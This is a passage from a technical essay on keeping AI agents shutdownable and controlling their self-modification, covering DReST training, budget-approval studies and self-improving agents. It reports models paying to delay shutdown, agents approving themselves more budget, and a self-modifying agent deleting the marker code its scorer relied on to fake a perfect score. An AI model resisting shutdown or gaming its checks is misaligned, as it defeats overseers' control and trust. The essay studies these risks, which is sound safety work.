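Outside a simple choice like this one, an agent seldom picks when it is shut down and can usually only change the odds. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads the agent to ignore those odds when it compares its options. In a test that researchers later gave to language models, an agent summarizing a legal case can spend time on a script that makes a late shutdown more likely, but the lost time makes its summary worse.

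| | Don't write the script | Write the script |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 65% | 25% |
| Score if shutdown is early | 3 | 1 |
| Score if shutdown is late | 9 | 7 |
| Expected score | 5.1 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score will write the script. A neutral agent compares scores at each length separately and won't write it, because the script lowers the score from 3 to 1 at one length and from 9 to 7 at the other. Thornley calls this property Neutrality, meaning that the agent never accepts a lower score to shift probability from one length to another. This holds whatever the agent's goal is. Even a neutral agent that only wanted to make paperclips would not give up any paperclips at a given length to live longer.

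### Training an agent to be neutral

The training method is a reward scheme called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. It changes an ordinary reward in two ways.

First, the agent's score is divided by the best score possible at the length it chose. In the analysis's example, the best possible score is 5 if the agent stops early and 9 if it stops late. Either of those earns 1, while an early 3 earns 0.6 and a late 7 earns about 0.78. This rewards the agent for working well but not for running longer.

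Second, the agent goes through a series of identical situations, and the reward for a length falls each time the agent chooses it. If the discount is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the late shutdown three more times than the early one, the reward for the late shutdown is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73 percent, of the reward for the early one. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random each time and then do the best work it can at that length.

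*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) first tested the scheme on simple agents that moved around a grid, and found that they learned both parts of this policy. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to neural-network agents and language models. Cullen and colleagues replaced the language-model results on 7 October 2026 because the order of the options had partly caused some of the earlier results.

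The grid agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. On new grids, agents trained with an ordinary reward always chose the same run length. Agents trained with DReST varied the length, and also collected 11 or 17 percent more of the coins available at their chosen length, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers suggest that choosing at random kept these agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

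For the language models, the updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* measures neutrality on a scale from 0, for a model that always chooses the same length, to 1, for a model that chooses two lengths equally often. Four models of 8 to 20 billion parameters scored at most 0.06 after training with an ordinary reward and between 0.65 and 0.88 after DReST. After DReST, they still chose the better piece of work at each length almost every time.

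The harder test used cases like the script, which the models had not been trained on. The table shows the share of answers in which the model paid to influence its shutdown. In the low-gain cases, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Low gain, ordinary reward | Low gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
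| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST reduced how often all four models gave something up to influence their shutdown, but on the main test every model still did so about two thirds of the time or more. A truly neutral agent would score 0 percent. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about an imaginary shutdown, with no tools and no real work to lose. The training moves models in the intended direction, but the results don't show whether it can make an agent reliably neutral.

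### Objections to neutral agents

DReST does not seem to merely make models more random. Randomness would push every answer towards 50 percent, but two of the models fell below 50 percent in the low-gain cases. In control questions where influencing shutdown also lowered the expected score, the DReST models chose it only 3 to 8 percent of the time, so they had not become careless in general.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. A longer run is often better because the agent can do more good in it, but a neutral agent ignores this. In the analysis example, an agent that always chose the late shutdown would score 9, while a neutral agent would average 7. If the late analysis scored 900, the neutral agent would still choose the early one half the time. The experiments can't show this loss because they compare each agent only with the best result at the length it chose.

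The researchers chose that measure because rewarding the total score would teach the agent to prefer longer runs. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful. In most real situations, every length remains possible whatever the agent does, so it has no length to pick at random. It behaves as though it couldn't affect when it shuts down, and works as well as it can in the time it gets. This reply is plausible for tasks such as repairing the logout, where most actions hardly affect the length of the run. It is weaker where a small effort would gain the agent much-needed time. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested usefulness in this everyday sense.

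Another objection is that incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable. A POST agent might swap a late 9 for an early 5, since it has no preference between them, and then the early 5 for a late 7, which is worse than what it started with. An agent that foresaw such trades might protect itself by filling the gaps in its preferences, and so lose its neutrality. Thornley replies that it can instead make a plan and stick to it, refusing any swap that would leave it worse off than when it started. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but an engineer only needs to know that an agent can do it.

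Neutrality also has gaps. It forbids giving anything up to delay shutdown, but gives no guidance when the delay requires no sacrifice. If an action improves the agent's work however long it runs before shutdown, and happens to make shutdown harder, a neutral agent will take it. The DReST models did so in 95 to 100 percent of the relevant control questions. Starting other agents could be such an action if they helped with the work. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replies that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide them, so people would probably notice. This is a reason to monitor the agent, but it does not guarantee that the agent will stay under control.

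Teaching an agent to be neutral in every situation could be as hard as teaching it to want the right things. Thornley expects it to be easier, because the condition is simple and a trainer can always observe how long a run lasted, but nobody has yet compared the two.

### Coding agents and their own budgets

Agents in ordinary use face a milder version of the same choice when they reach a spending limit and the run will end unless someone extends the limit. Ramp's study *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes what happened when coding agents had a say in whether to extend it. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has an interest in the conclusion that agents need outside control.

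Ramp ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in a minimal harness on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, with a starting budget of 50,000 tokens per task. It first showed the agent a running count of tokens used and remaining, and warned that exceeding the limit would fail the task. Across more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, the agents never mentioned the budget, and neither their token use nor their success rate changed noticeably. Scoring the agents on how few tokens they used made no difference either. Ramp then added a tool for requesting more budget, and no agent used it in over 5,000 turns.

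Ramp next required the agent to approve or deny itself more budget when it reached the limit. The agent approved more 97 percent of the time when the instructions presented continuing as the default, and 79 percent of the time when they presented approval and denial as equal options.

Many of those runs may have been close to success, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a mistake. The 18-point difference is more telling, because the wording changed but the state of the work did not. Ramp does not state how many decisions the two percentages are based on, so their precision is unknown. It offers two explanations: models judge their own work leniently, and an agent told to finish a task has no incentive to stop. A reward for finishing creates the same incentive to continue.

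Ramp therefore gave the decision to a separate model, the approver. When the agent reaches its limit, the harness freezes it and sends the approver the task and a record of the tokens used, files changed, tests run and commands executed. The approver doesn't see the agent's opinion of its own progress. It scores 1 point for approving a run that succeeds, 0 for approving one that fails, and half a point for denying any run, so it should approve whenever the chance of success is above 50 percent.

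Ramp tested six models as approvers on 100 runs that had reached the budget limit. Half of the runs would have succeeded with more budget, and half would have failed.

| Approver | Approved, of runs that would succeed | Approved, of runs that would fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 52% | 54% |
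| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 38% | 67% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, and with 100 runs a score of up to about 60 percent could be luck. Only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than chance, and even they refused more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Ramp writes that four of the six models approved almost every run, but its figures show those models approving only 53 to 59 percent, so its details warrant caution.

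The approvers could not judge a task's chance of success from the state of the work. When Ramp gave them the true chance for each task, all six made the right decision every time, so they had no trouble with the arithmetic.

The approvers were also easy to sway. When Ramp added a short recommendation from "a colleague" to the approver's instructions, GPT-5.4 Mini decided correctly 98 percent of the time if the advice was right and 6 percent of the time if it was wrong. An approver that read the working agent's optimistic account might be just as easy to mislead, which supports Ramp's choice to leave that account out.

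Separating the two roles therefore removes the agent's interest in continuing but does not produce a good forecast. The harness also has to enforce a limit, because otherwise an agent could keep going without ever asking an approver for more budget.

### Foreseeing what a task will cost

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make that forecast about their own runs. It used five models on four kinds of task: solving a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, running searches that combine several pieces of information, repairing software from SWE-bench, and managing a simulated warehouse.

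The method has two stages, so that forecasting doesn't interfere with the work. The agent first carries out the task with no budget constraint, and the researchers record every turn. They then show the same model the record up to each turn and ask how much more budget the task needs. The model must either give a lower and an upper bound or declare the task impossible. The researchers compare each answer with what happened in the recorded run. They recorded 128 runs per model on three of the tasks and 64 on the software repairs.

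All five models were too optimistic on all four tasks, underestimating the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Skill at the task correlated only weakly with skill at forecasting, at about 0.35. On the software repairs, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, at 72 percent, but the budget it still needed fell within its predicted bounds only 30 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant succeeded 58 percent of the time, and its bounds held the true figure 44 percent of the time.

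The models were also slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

This kind of optimism distorts the decision to continue because the agent overestimates its chance of success and underestimates the remaining cost. The agent should go on if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success is more than the remaining cost. What it has already spent doesn't matter, because stopping won't bring that back. Suppose a working logout is worth $20 to the developer. An agent that expects a 70 percent chance of success for another $4 expects to gain $10 by continuing. If the true figures are 10 percent and $8, continuing loses $6 on average.

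Training can correct some of this. Training on worked examples raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether a Sokoban task was still possible from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. Its resource estimates improved less, and even after further training with rewards, just under half of its ranges contained the true amount. When Lin and colleagues moved trained models to a different kind of task, the models earned only 17 to 36 percent of the reward they had earned on the original one. An operator would probably have to train the forecaster on the tasks it will face.

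### Stopping too early

An agent can also give up on work it would have finished. Ramp's approvers made this mistake whenever they refused a run that only needed more tokens. A badly designed reward can make an agent give up routinely. When Lin and colleagues trained the small Qwen model by reward without first training it on worked examples, it either called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

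They also measured how the two errors trade off under a simple rule that ends a run the first time the model labels the task impossible. A false alarm occurs when the model labels a task impossible in a run that later succeeded.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms, per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |
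| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |

These savings are possible even though models recognize failure late, because the rule needs only one alarm. A long run gives the model many chances to raise it, even if most of its judgments are too optimistic.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. At 3.3 percent per judgment, a run of ten turns would have a 29 percent chance of a false alarm if the judgments were independent. Overall success fell by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, partly because many runs were short and perhaps because false alarms tended to occur in the same runs. Success could fall further in much longer runs. The savings don't account for the tokens the model uses to make a forecast at every turn.

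Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose 35 of 100 runs fail, all runs use the same number of tokens, and the rule saves half the tokens of the failed runs but loses three successes. It then saves the tokens of 17.5 full runs, or nearly six runs for each lost success. If a run costs $2, that is about $12 per lost success. This could be worthwhile for a batch of low-value jobs, but not for a repair that would take a developer an hour.

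In the second case, the harness could respond to an alarm by asking the developer whether to continue. Over the same 100 runs, with alarms in 55 percent of the failed ones, the developer would receive about 22 questions, 19 of them about runs that were going to fail. A false alarm would take a few minutes of the developer's attention, and the agent could then resume, having lost only the time it spent waiting.

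## Changing itself: limits on edits to memory, instructions and code

When a run ends, the agent stops revising its plan and its patch, but its changes to itself, such as the logout agent's note to ignore the failing test, remain in effect. Limiting a run's length therefore does little to limit self-modification.

### How long an edit lasts and what it affects

| What the agent edits | How long the edit lasts | What it affects |
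|---|---|---|
| Working notes in the history | Until the run ends | The current task |
| Stored memory | Until someone deletes it | Later tasks in which the harness loads it |
| Standing instructions | Until someone changes them | Every later task in the project |
| Tools and harness code | Until someone restores the old version | What the agent can do, and which checks it must pass |
| Weights | Until someone restores an earlier copy | Everything the model does |

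Working notes don't count as self-modification. A developer can read and delete a stored memory, an instruction or a tool. An operator can undo a change to the model's weights by restoring a saved copy, but nobody can tell what the change will do by reading billions of numbers.

Agents that rewrite their own code already exist. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which changes its own program while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works on a software bug.

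### Edits to the part that judges later edits

A bad patch to the logout function leaves the test as it was, so the test can still reveal the fault. But a one-line note telling the agent to ignore the test affects how it judges every later patch. If a verifier rejects 90 percent of harmful edits, about two of the first 20 that the agent proposes will get through. If one of those two weakens the verifier so that it rejects only half, about ten of the next 20 harmful edits will get through.

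Whether an agent would choose to corrupt its own judgment depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have then, so it benefits from adopting a goal that rates every situation as perfect. An "ignorant" agent doesn't foresee that changing itself will change its behaviour, so it is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself. A "realistic" agent foresees the change and scores the result by its present goal. If it starts with an optimal policy, it makes only changes that keep its behaviour optimal.

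This guarantee requires perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, misunderstand their environment or weigh the future wrongly against the present. They found that self-modification can make such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially, and can gradually misalign an initially aligned agent. Every real agent has some of these flaws, so a designer can't rely on an agent's good intentions to keep its edits safe.

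### Would a modest agent stay modest?

A designer might instead build an agent that doesn't try very hard. A maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected value, while a satisficer accepts any option whose expected value reaches a target. If the target is nine paperclips, for example, a satisficer can stop once it has a 90 percent chance of having made ten, and has no need to turn the rest of the world into paperclips.

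Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this modesty will not last if the agent can rewrite itself:

1. A maximiser with the same goal does at least as well on average, because wherever the two agents choose differently, the maximiser's choice has the higher expected value.
2. If a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its target, a maximiser could carry out the strategy too.
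3. Turning itself into a maximiser may be simpler than working out the details of the strategy.
4. The satisficer accepts anything that reaches the target, so nothing in its rule excludes the rewrite.

Armstrong makes an exception for cases in which other agents punish maximisers. Otherwise, he concludes, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless very careful programming prevents them from becoming maximisers.

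A reader of Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, but gets ten if she refuses them. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so her expected winnings before the toss are 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse them, which would raise her expected winnings to her target of 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

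Sally needs a way to alter her later choice. She could edit her own decision rule, commit herself before the toss to refusing the nine, or build a maximiser and let it play for her. A hard limit on edits to the agent's code blocks only the first route. To block the other two, the designer also has to restrict the agent's ability to make commitments that bind its later choices and to start other agents. In most of today's agents, the model cannot change its weights, but a rule such as "stop when all the tests pass" often sits in an instruction file. An agent with write access to that file could replace the rule with "keep improving the code".

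**Whether a penalty on edits would block the change.** Suppose Sally loses *c* paperclips if she rewrites herself. Rewriting is then worth 9 − *c*, and staying as she is remains worth 8.5. With any positive penalty, neither option reaches nine, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine what she does. If she falls back on the better option, she still rewrites herself whenever *c* is below 0.5. If she expects to play 20 games, one rewrite gains her ten paperclips, so the penalty has to exceed ten to stop her. Scaling the penalty with the size of the edit, as the stability price does for plans, would hardly help, because the difference between "accept nine or more" and "take the highest" may be a single line of code.

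A penalty on edits works better if the agent can already reach its target. Sally can meet a target of eight whether or not she edits herself, so a rule to prefer the acceptable option with the smaller penalty will keep her as she is. The penalty can therefore break ties when the target is easy, but it is unreliable when the agent struggles to reach the target.

One objection is that Armstrong builds the problem into his definition. If Sally's goal stopped at nine paperclips, she would value nine and ten equally and have no reason to rewrite herself. Armstrong replies that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a limit on how much it can value, and that it might obsessively count its nine paperclips to make sure it has them. The capped goal does avoid one odd result of Armstrong's definition, under which a satisficer would be content with a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup>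 paperclips because the average is ten. An agent with the capped goal would refuse that gamble.

The argument is a convincing warning that giving an agent a "good enough" target doesn't stop it from editing that target away. But an agent that can meet its target whether or not it changes has no preference between the two, so the argument doesn't show that satisficers generally want to change, as the title suggests. If an agent may edit itself, the choice of which edits to accept has to depend on something other than its own modest target.

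### Accepting only what the agent can prove

The strictest acceptance rule comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. His machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile:

1. The designer writes a program with one part that works on the task and another that searches for proofs. The program includes axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which scores success and counts the cost of computation.
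2. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites. For each one, it looks for a proof that switching now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program alone.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. Otherwise it keeps searching.

A machine that leaves its program alone could still find a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that waiting is no better. Schmidhuber shows that every accepted rewrite is therefore the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources. The machine may also replace its proof searcher, because the old searcher must first prove that the new one is worth having.

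Proofs of this kind are hard to obtain, which limits this method. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements, and many more if its time is limited. Schmidhuber answers that people can't do much either when no proof exists, but engineers improve software all the time by trying changes and measuring the results. To prove that a new instruction would help the logout agent, someone would need axioms that predict how a language model reacts to it, and nobody has those. A proof also shows only that a rewrite is useful according to the utility function. If that function leaves out customers' privacy, the machine can prove that a rewrite is useful and still harm them.

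### Accepting what scores well

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a test score. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and builds an archive of modified versions. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on 10 programming tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well. Every version that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

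After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes gave the agent more precise editing tools and had it make several attempts at a task and choose among them. The gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the modified one solved 59.5 percent.

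Keeping weak versions proved useful. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a rule of accepting only improvements would have rejected them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent always modified the latest version, the results were worse. The low-scoring versions ran only in sandboxes, so they could contribute to the search without doing any real work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

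However, test scores are noisy. For an agent that solves about half its tasks, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points on a 60-task test and about 7 on a 200-task test. Chance cannot explain a gain of 30 points, but it can easily hide the effect of a single edit or create the appearance of one.

An agent can also raise its score without improving. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce a fault in which the model wrote out imaginary tool results instead of calling the tool. The harness marked every real tool call, and a scoring program checked the model's own text for those marks, which would indicate an imitated call. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the marks, although its instructions told it not to change them, so the scoring program found none even though the fault remained.

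Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring program from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more frequent when the program was visible. Hiding it was not enough, because the program relied on marks produced by code that the agent could edit. Designers therefore have to protect both the verifier and the records it reads. In the main system, no agent could alter the archive or the rule for choosing which agent to modify next.

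### A risk budget for fifty edits

Even a good test sometimes misses a harmful edit, and the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of edits. If each accepted edit has an independent 2 percent chance of being harmful, the probability that at least one of 50 accepted edits is harmful is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 percent.

A risk budget divides an acceptable total risk among the edits. To keep the chance of any harmful edit among 50 to at most 5 percent, an operator can allow each edit a 0.1 percent chance of harm. This works because of the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The 64 percent figure assumes that the edits are independent, but the union bound holds whether or not they are.

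| How the harmful edits are related | 2% each, 50 edits | 0.1% each, 50 edits |
|---|---|---|
| All of them occur together or not at all | 2% | 0.1% |
| They occur independently | 64% | 4.9% |
| No two ever occur together | 100% | 5% |

An agent's edits are rarely independent. A later edit often builds on an earlier one, and a test with a blind spot may miss the same fault every time. The union bound holds however the edits are related, and at small probabilities it is only slightly stricter than a limit that assumes independence, which would allow 0.103 percent per edit instead of 0.1 percent.

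The allowances don't have to be equal. An operator could give 0.3 percent to each of ten important edits and 0.05 percent to each of 40 minor ones, for the same total of 5 percent. But the individual probabilities have to be right, and low ones are hard to establish. To be 95 percent confident that the rate of harm is below 2 percent, an operator needs about 150 trials without harm, and for 0.1 percent, about 3,000.

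If the percentages are the test's error rates, the budget also has to count rejected proposals. When a test wrongly accepts one useless edit in 1,000, an agent that proposes 1,000 useless edits has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Accepting what passes a statistical test

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, build an acceptance rule around such a budget. They count as an error any accepted change that fails to improve the agent's expected score, whether it makes the score worse or has no effect. The operator chooses the probability of ever making such an error, for example 5 percent, and the rule works as follows:

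1. The agent proposes changes and may try them out on development data.
2. The system freezes one candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. Before it sees any new results, the system sets aside part of the error allowance for this attempt.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh examples and adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that part of the allowance.
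5. It records the allowance as spent, even if the candidate failed or the attempt was interrupted.

If the number of attempts is not known in advance, the system can give attempt number *k* a share of *δ*/(*k*(*k* + 1)), where *δ* is the total. With a total of 5 percent, the first attempt gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth 0.045 percent. The shares never add up to more than 5 percent, however many attempts there are. The guarantee uses the union bound, so the attempts need not be independent. But each test must be valid given everything that led the agent to choose that candidate, so the comparison needs fresh examples.

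A smaller allowance requires more evidence. By a formula from Wu and colleagues, an 80 percent chance of accepting a change that raises the score by 5 percentage points takes about 7,200 comparisons if the allowance is 5 percent, and about 12,100 if it is 0.1 percent. The size of the improvement matters far more, since the same test needs 25 times as many comparisons for a gain of 1 point. More efficient tests may need fewer, but for a coding agent each comparison means running two versions on a whole task.

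In one experiment, Wu and colleagues tried different rules for accepting changes to the settings of a program that solves 36 mathematical problems. They simulated 2,000 runs, each with 40 proposed changes.

| Acceptance rule | Runs with at least one error | Problems solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
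| Total allowance of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The statistical test avoided many errors, but here the total allowance did no better than testing each change separately. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate solutions, quick screening alone made no errors and did as well as the stricter rules. In a set of artificial problems, the total allowance reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4 percent to at most 0.2 percent. But almost all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and it rejected so many useful changes that the agent ended up worse off. The operator has to decide whether a rare harmful edit would be bad enough to justify that loss.

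Wu and colleagues also applied the rule to a real image classifier. The rule accepted one change, which raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development data but showed no gain on the fresh sample, so the rule rejected it. Two attempts are too few to show how the rule performs over a long series. Wu and colleagues no longer count some results from their earlier experiments as certified improvements, because the published graphs don't support them.

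The guarantee covers only the chosen score. It does not limit how much damage an accepted change might do in a rare case, and it no longer holds if the tasks change. The agent must also not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of its budget it has used. Changing any of these needs a separate justification, because a test under the old rule can't authorize a new one. An agent that relies on statistics must leave its evaluator unchanged, whereas Schmidhuber's machine may replace its own once it has a proof.

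### How experience can make an agent less safe

None of these acceptance rules detects harm that its score doesn't measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm, even without an attacker. The paper studies changes to an agent's memory, tools, workflow and weights.

A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software faults for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned in memory. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 percent beforehand to 54.4 percent with the stored strategies in its context. The comparison does not separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of giving the model more text to read.

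In a second experiment, which shows the cause more clearly, a customer-service agent went through 100 simulated conversations and remembered the ratings it received. Its behaviour was stable until about the sixtieth conversation, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned that refunds bring high ratings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which an agent stores its well-rated runs and later retrieves the ones that resemble its current task. A cap on the number of stored memories would not have prevented this failure, because a single memory was enough to cause it.

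**Tools.** Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool made for the first task could be unsafe in the second. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks archives and later use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of the second tasks. When offered public software with hidden malicious code, even the most careful model refused to turn it into a tool only 7.3 percent of the time.

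**Workflow.** Another system revised its own procedure for writing code until it settled on producing three solutions and combining them. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, although nothing in the procedure looks dangerous. When combining solutions, the system tended to favour the most detailed one, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

**Weights.** Models trained on tasks they had written themselves also became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. The decline was gradual, so limiting the number of training rounds and testing safety between them could help more here than with the refund memory.

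Simple instructions repaired part of the damage. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. When they asked agents to assess public software before using it, one model's refusals rose from 7.3 to 69 percent. Agents using that model still accepted nearly a third of the malicious software, so a designer would want a check outside the model as well.

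Some of these failures would be easy to detect. An agent that refuses 54.4 percent of harmful requests has about a 0.2 percent chance of refusing ten in a row, assuming independent answers. A ten-question safety test after each round of learning would therefore almost certainly have exposed the change in the coding agent. An operator who lets an agent learn should test for prohibited behavior as well as performance, and keep a copy of the earlier memory to restore.

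Forbidding all stored memory would also give up its benefits. *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026) gave research agents a memory that carried lessons from one machine-learning task to another. In a preliminary test on six tasks, the agents with memory did better on four, about the same on one and worse on one. In one case, the memory led an agent to look for delays in loading the data before changing the model.

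### Agents that revise training data on a budget

An agent can also prepare the data that changes a model's weights. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this with a limit of $500 and 16 hours per run. Four agents each tried to improve a separate, smaller model on six benchmarks. Each agent wrote training data, had a fixed service train the model on it, studied the results and tried again. It could not change the training program or the scoring.

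In 14 of the 24 runs, a later attempt beat the first. But in 23 runs, agents continued after their best attempt, and 18 of those runs ended with a lower score while five only matched the peak. As with repeated revision of an answer, continuing was harmless only if someone kept the best version. The agents could submit an earlier model, so the extra attempts mostly wasted money. On one benchmark, they spent between $24 and $97 after reaching their best score. A $500 budget did not prevent this, because no run came close to using it up. A rule to stop after two or three attempts without improvement would have saved some of that money, but it would also have stopped one agent that stayed below 15 percent for eight attempts and then jumped to 55 percent.

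An agent can also pick its best attempt without being required to improve on the untrained model. In four of the 24 runs, the agent submitted a model that scored lower than the untrained one, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. Each result comes from a single run, and the agents chose their models on the same tasks that determined the final score.

Meng and colleagues also tried a case closer to self-modification, in which an agent running on Kimi K2.6 prepared training data for another copy of the same model. The untrained model solved 33 percent of the tasks. The agent's first scored attempt solved 8 percent, and later ones reached 21 percent. To test whether training itself was lowering the score, the agent then trained the model for one step on one tiny example. This version solved 22 percent, and the agent chose it as the best. Such a small change should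 have left the score close to 33 percent, so part of the gap may come from chance or from differences in how the trial ran the two versions. A rule that compared each candidate with the current model would still have rejected every attempt.

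## Setting a budget and enforcing it

The agents that prepared training data never reached their $500 limit, but a limit on attempts without improvement would have stopped some of them. Whoever sets a budget therefore has to decide what to count as well as how much to allow.

### What to count

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) groups the resources a programming task uses into money, risk and human attention. Software can count more specific units, but each leaves something out.

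| Unit | What a cap limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The bill for running the model | A harmful action that takes few tokens |
| Steps | The length of the run | How much happens in one step |
| Revisions | Damage from rewriting correct work | Everything the agent does between revisions |
| Actions with outside effects | The number of messages, bookings or deletions | How serious each one is |
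| Expected loss | The number of risky actions and their severity | Losses that somebody estimated wrongly |
| Human attention | Interruptions to the people in charge | Harm from actions that need no approval |

Tokens are the easiest to count, and long tasks can use many of them. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, on which runs averaged 27.2 million tokens. But a command that deletes the live session records may take only 30 tokens, so no token cap that leaves the agent able to work would prevent it.

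Lin and colleagues distinguish an internal budget, the tokens the model generates, from an external budget, the costs the agent commits to in its environment. In their simulated warehouse, an agent can fill the shelves or take on debt with very little reasoning, so its internal budget hardly restricts its external one.

A designer can count outside effects using the reversibility classes that Zhai and colleagues defined. Reading a file might not count at all, a booking the agent can cancel for a fee might count toward a limit of five, and an irreversible action might count toward a separate limit of zero or one.

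Expected loss also takes severity into account. An action with a 1 percent chance of losing $500 would use $5 of the budget. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a related measure that counts the loss that could remain after any attempt to undo an action. This loss is hard to estimate because actions differ widely, their losses may be connected, and whoever declares the estimate may have an interest in keeping it low. Mohammadi regards making these estimates cautiously as the main unsolved problem.

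Attention is also hard to measure, because a person can approve a request without reading it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but people who approve nearly everything may stop checking. A budget of three questions per run would leave the user more attention for each.

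### A retry cap from logs

A company can use records of earlier runs to decide how many attempts to allow. Suppose a correct repair is worth $20. Each attempt costs $1 to run and has a 2 percent chance of causing $30 of damage, an expected loss of $0.60. The expected cost of an attempt is therefore $1.60, so an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 8 percent ($1.60/$20).

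The company has logs of 1,000 runs in which the agent could make up to four attempts:

| Attempt | Runs that reached it | Successes | Chance of success | Expected value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
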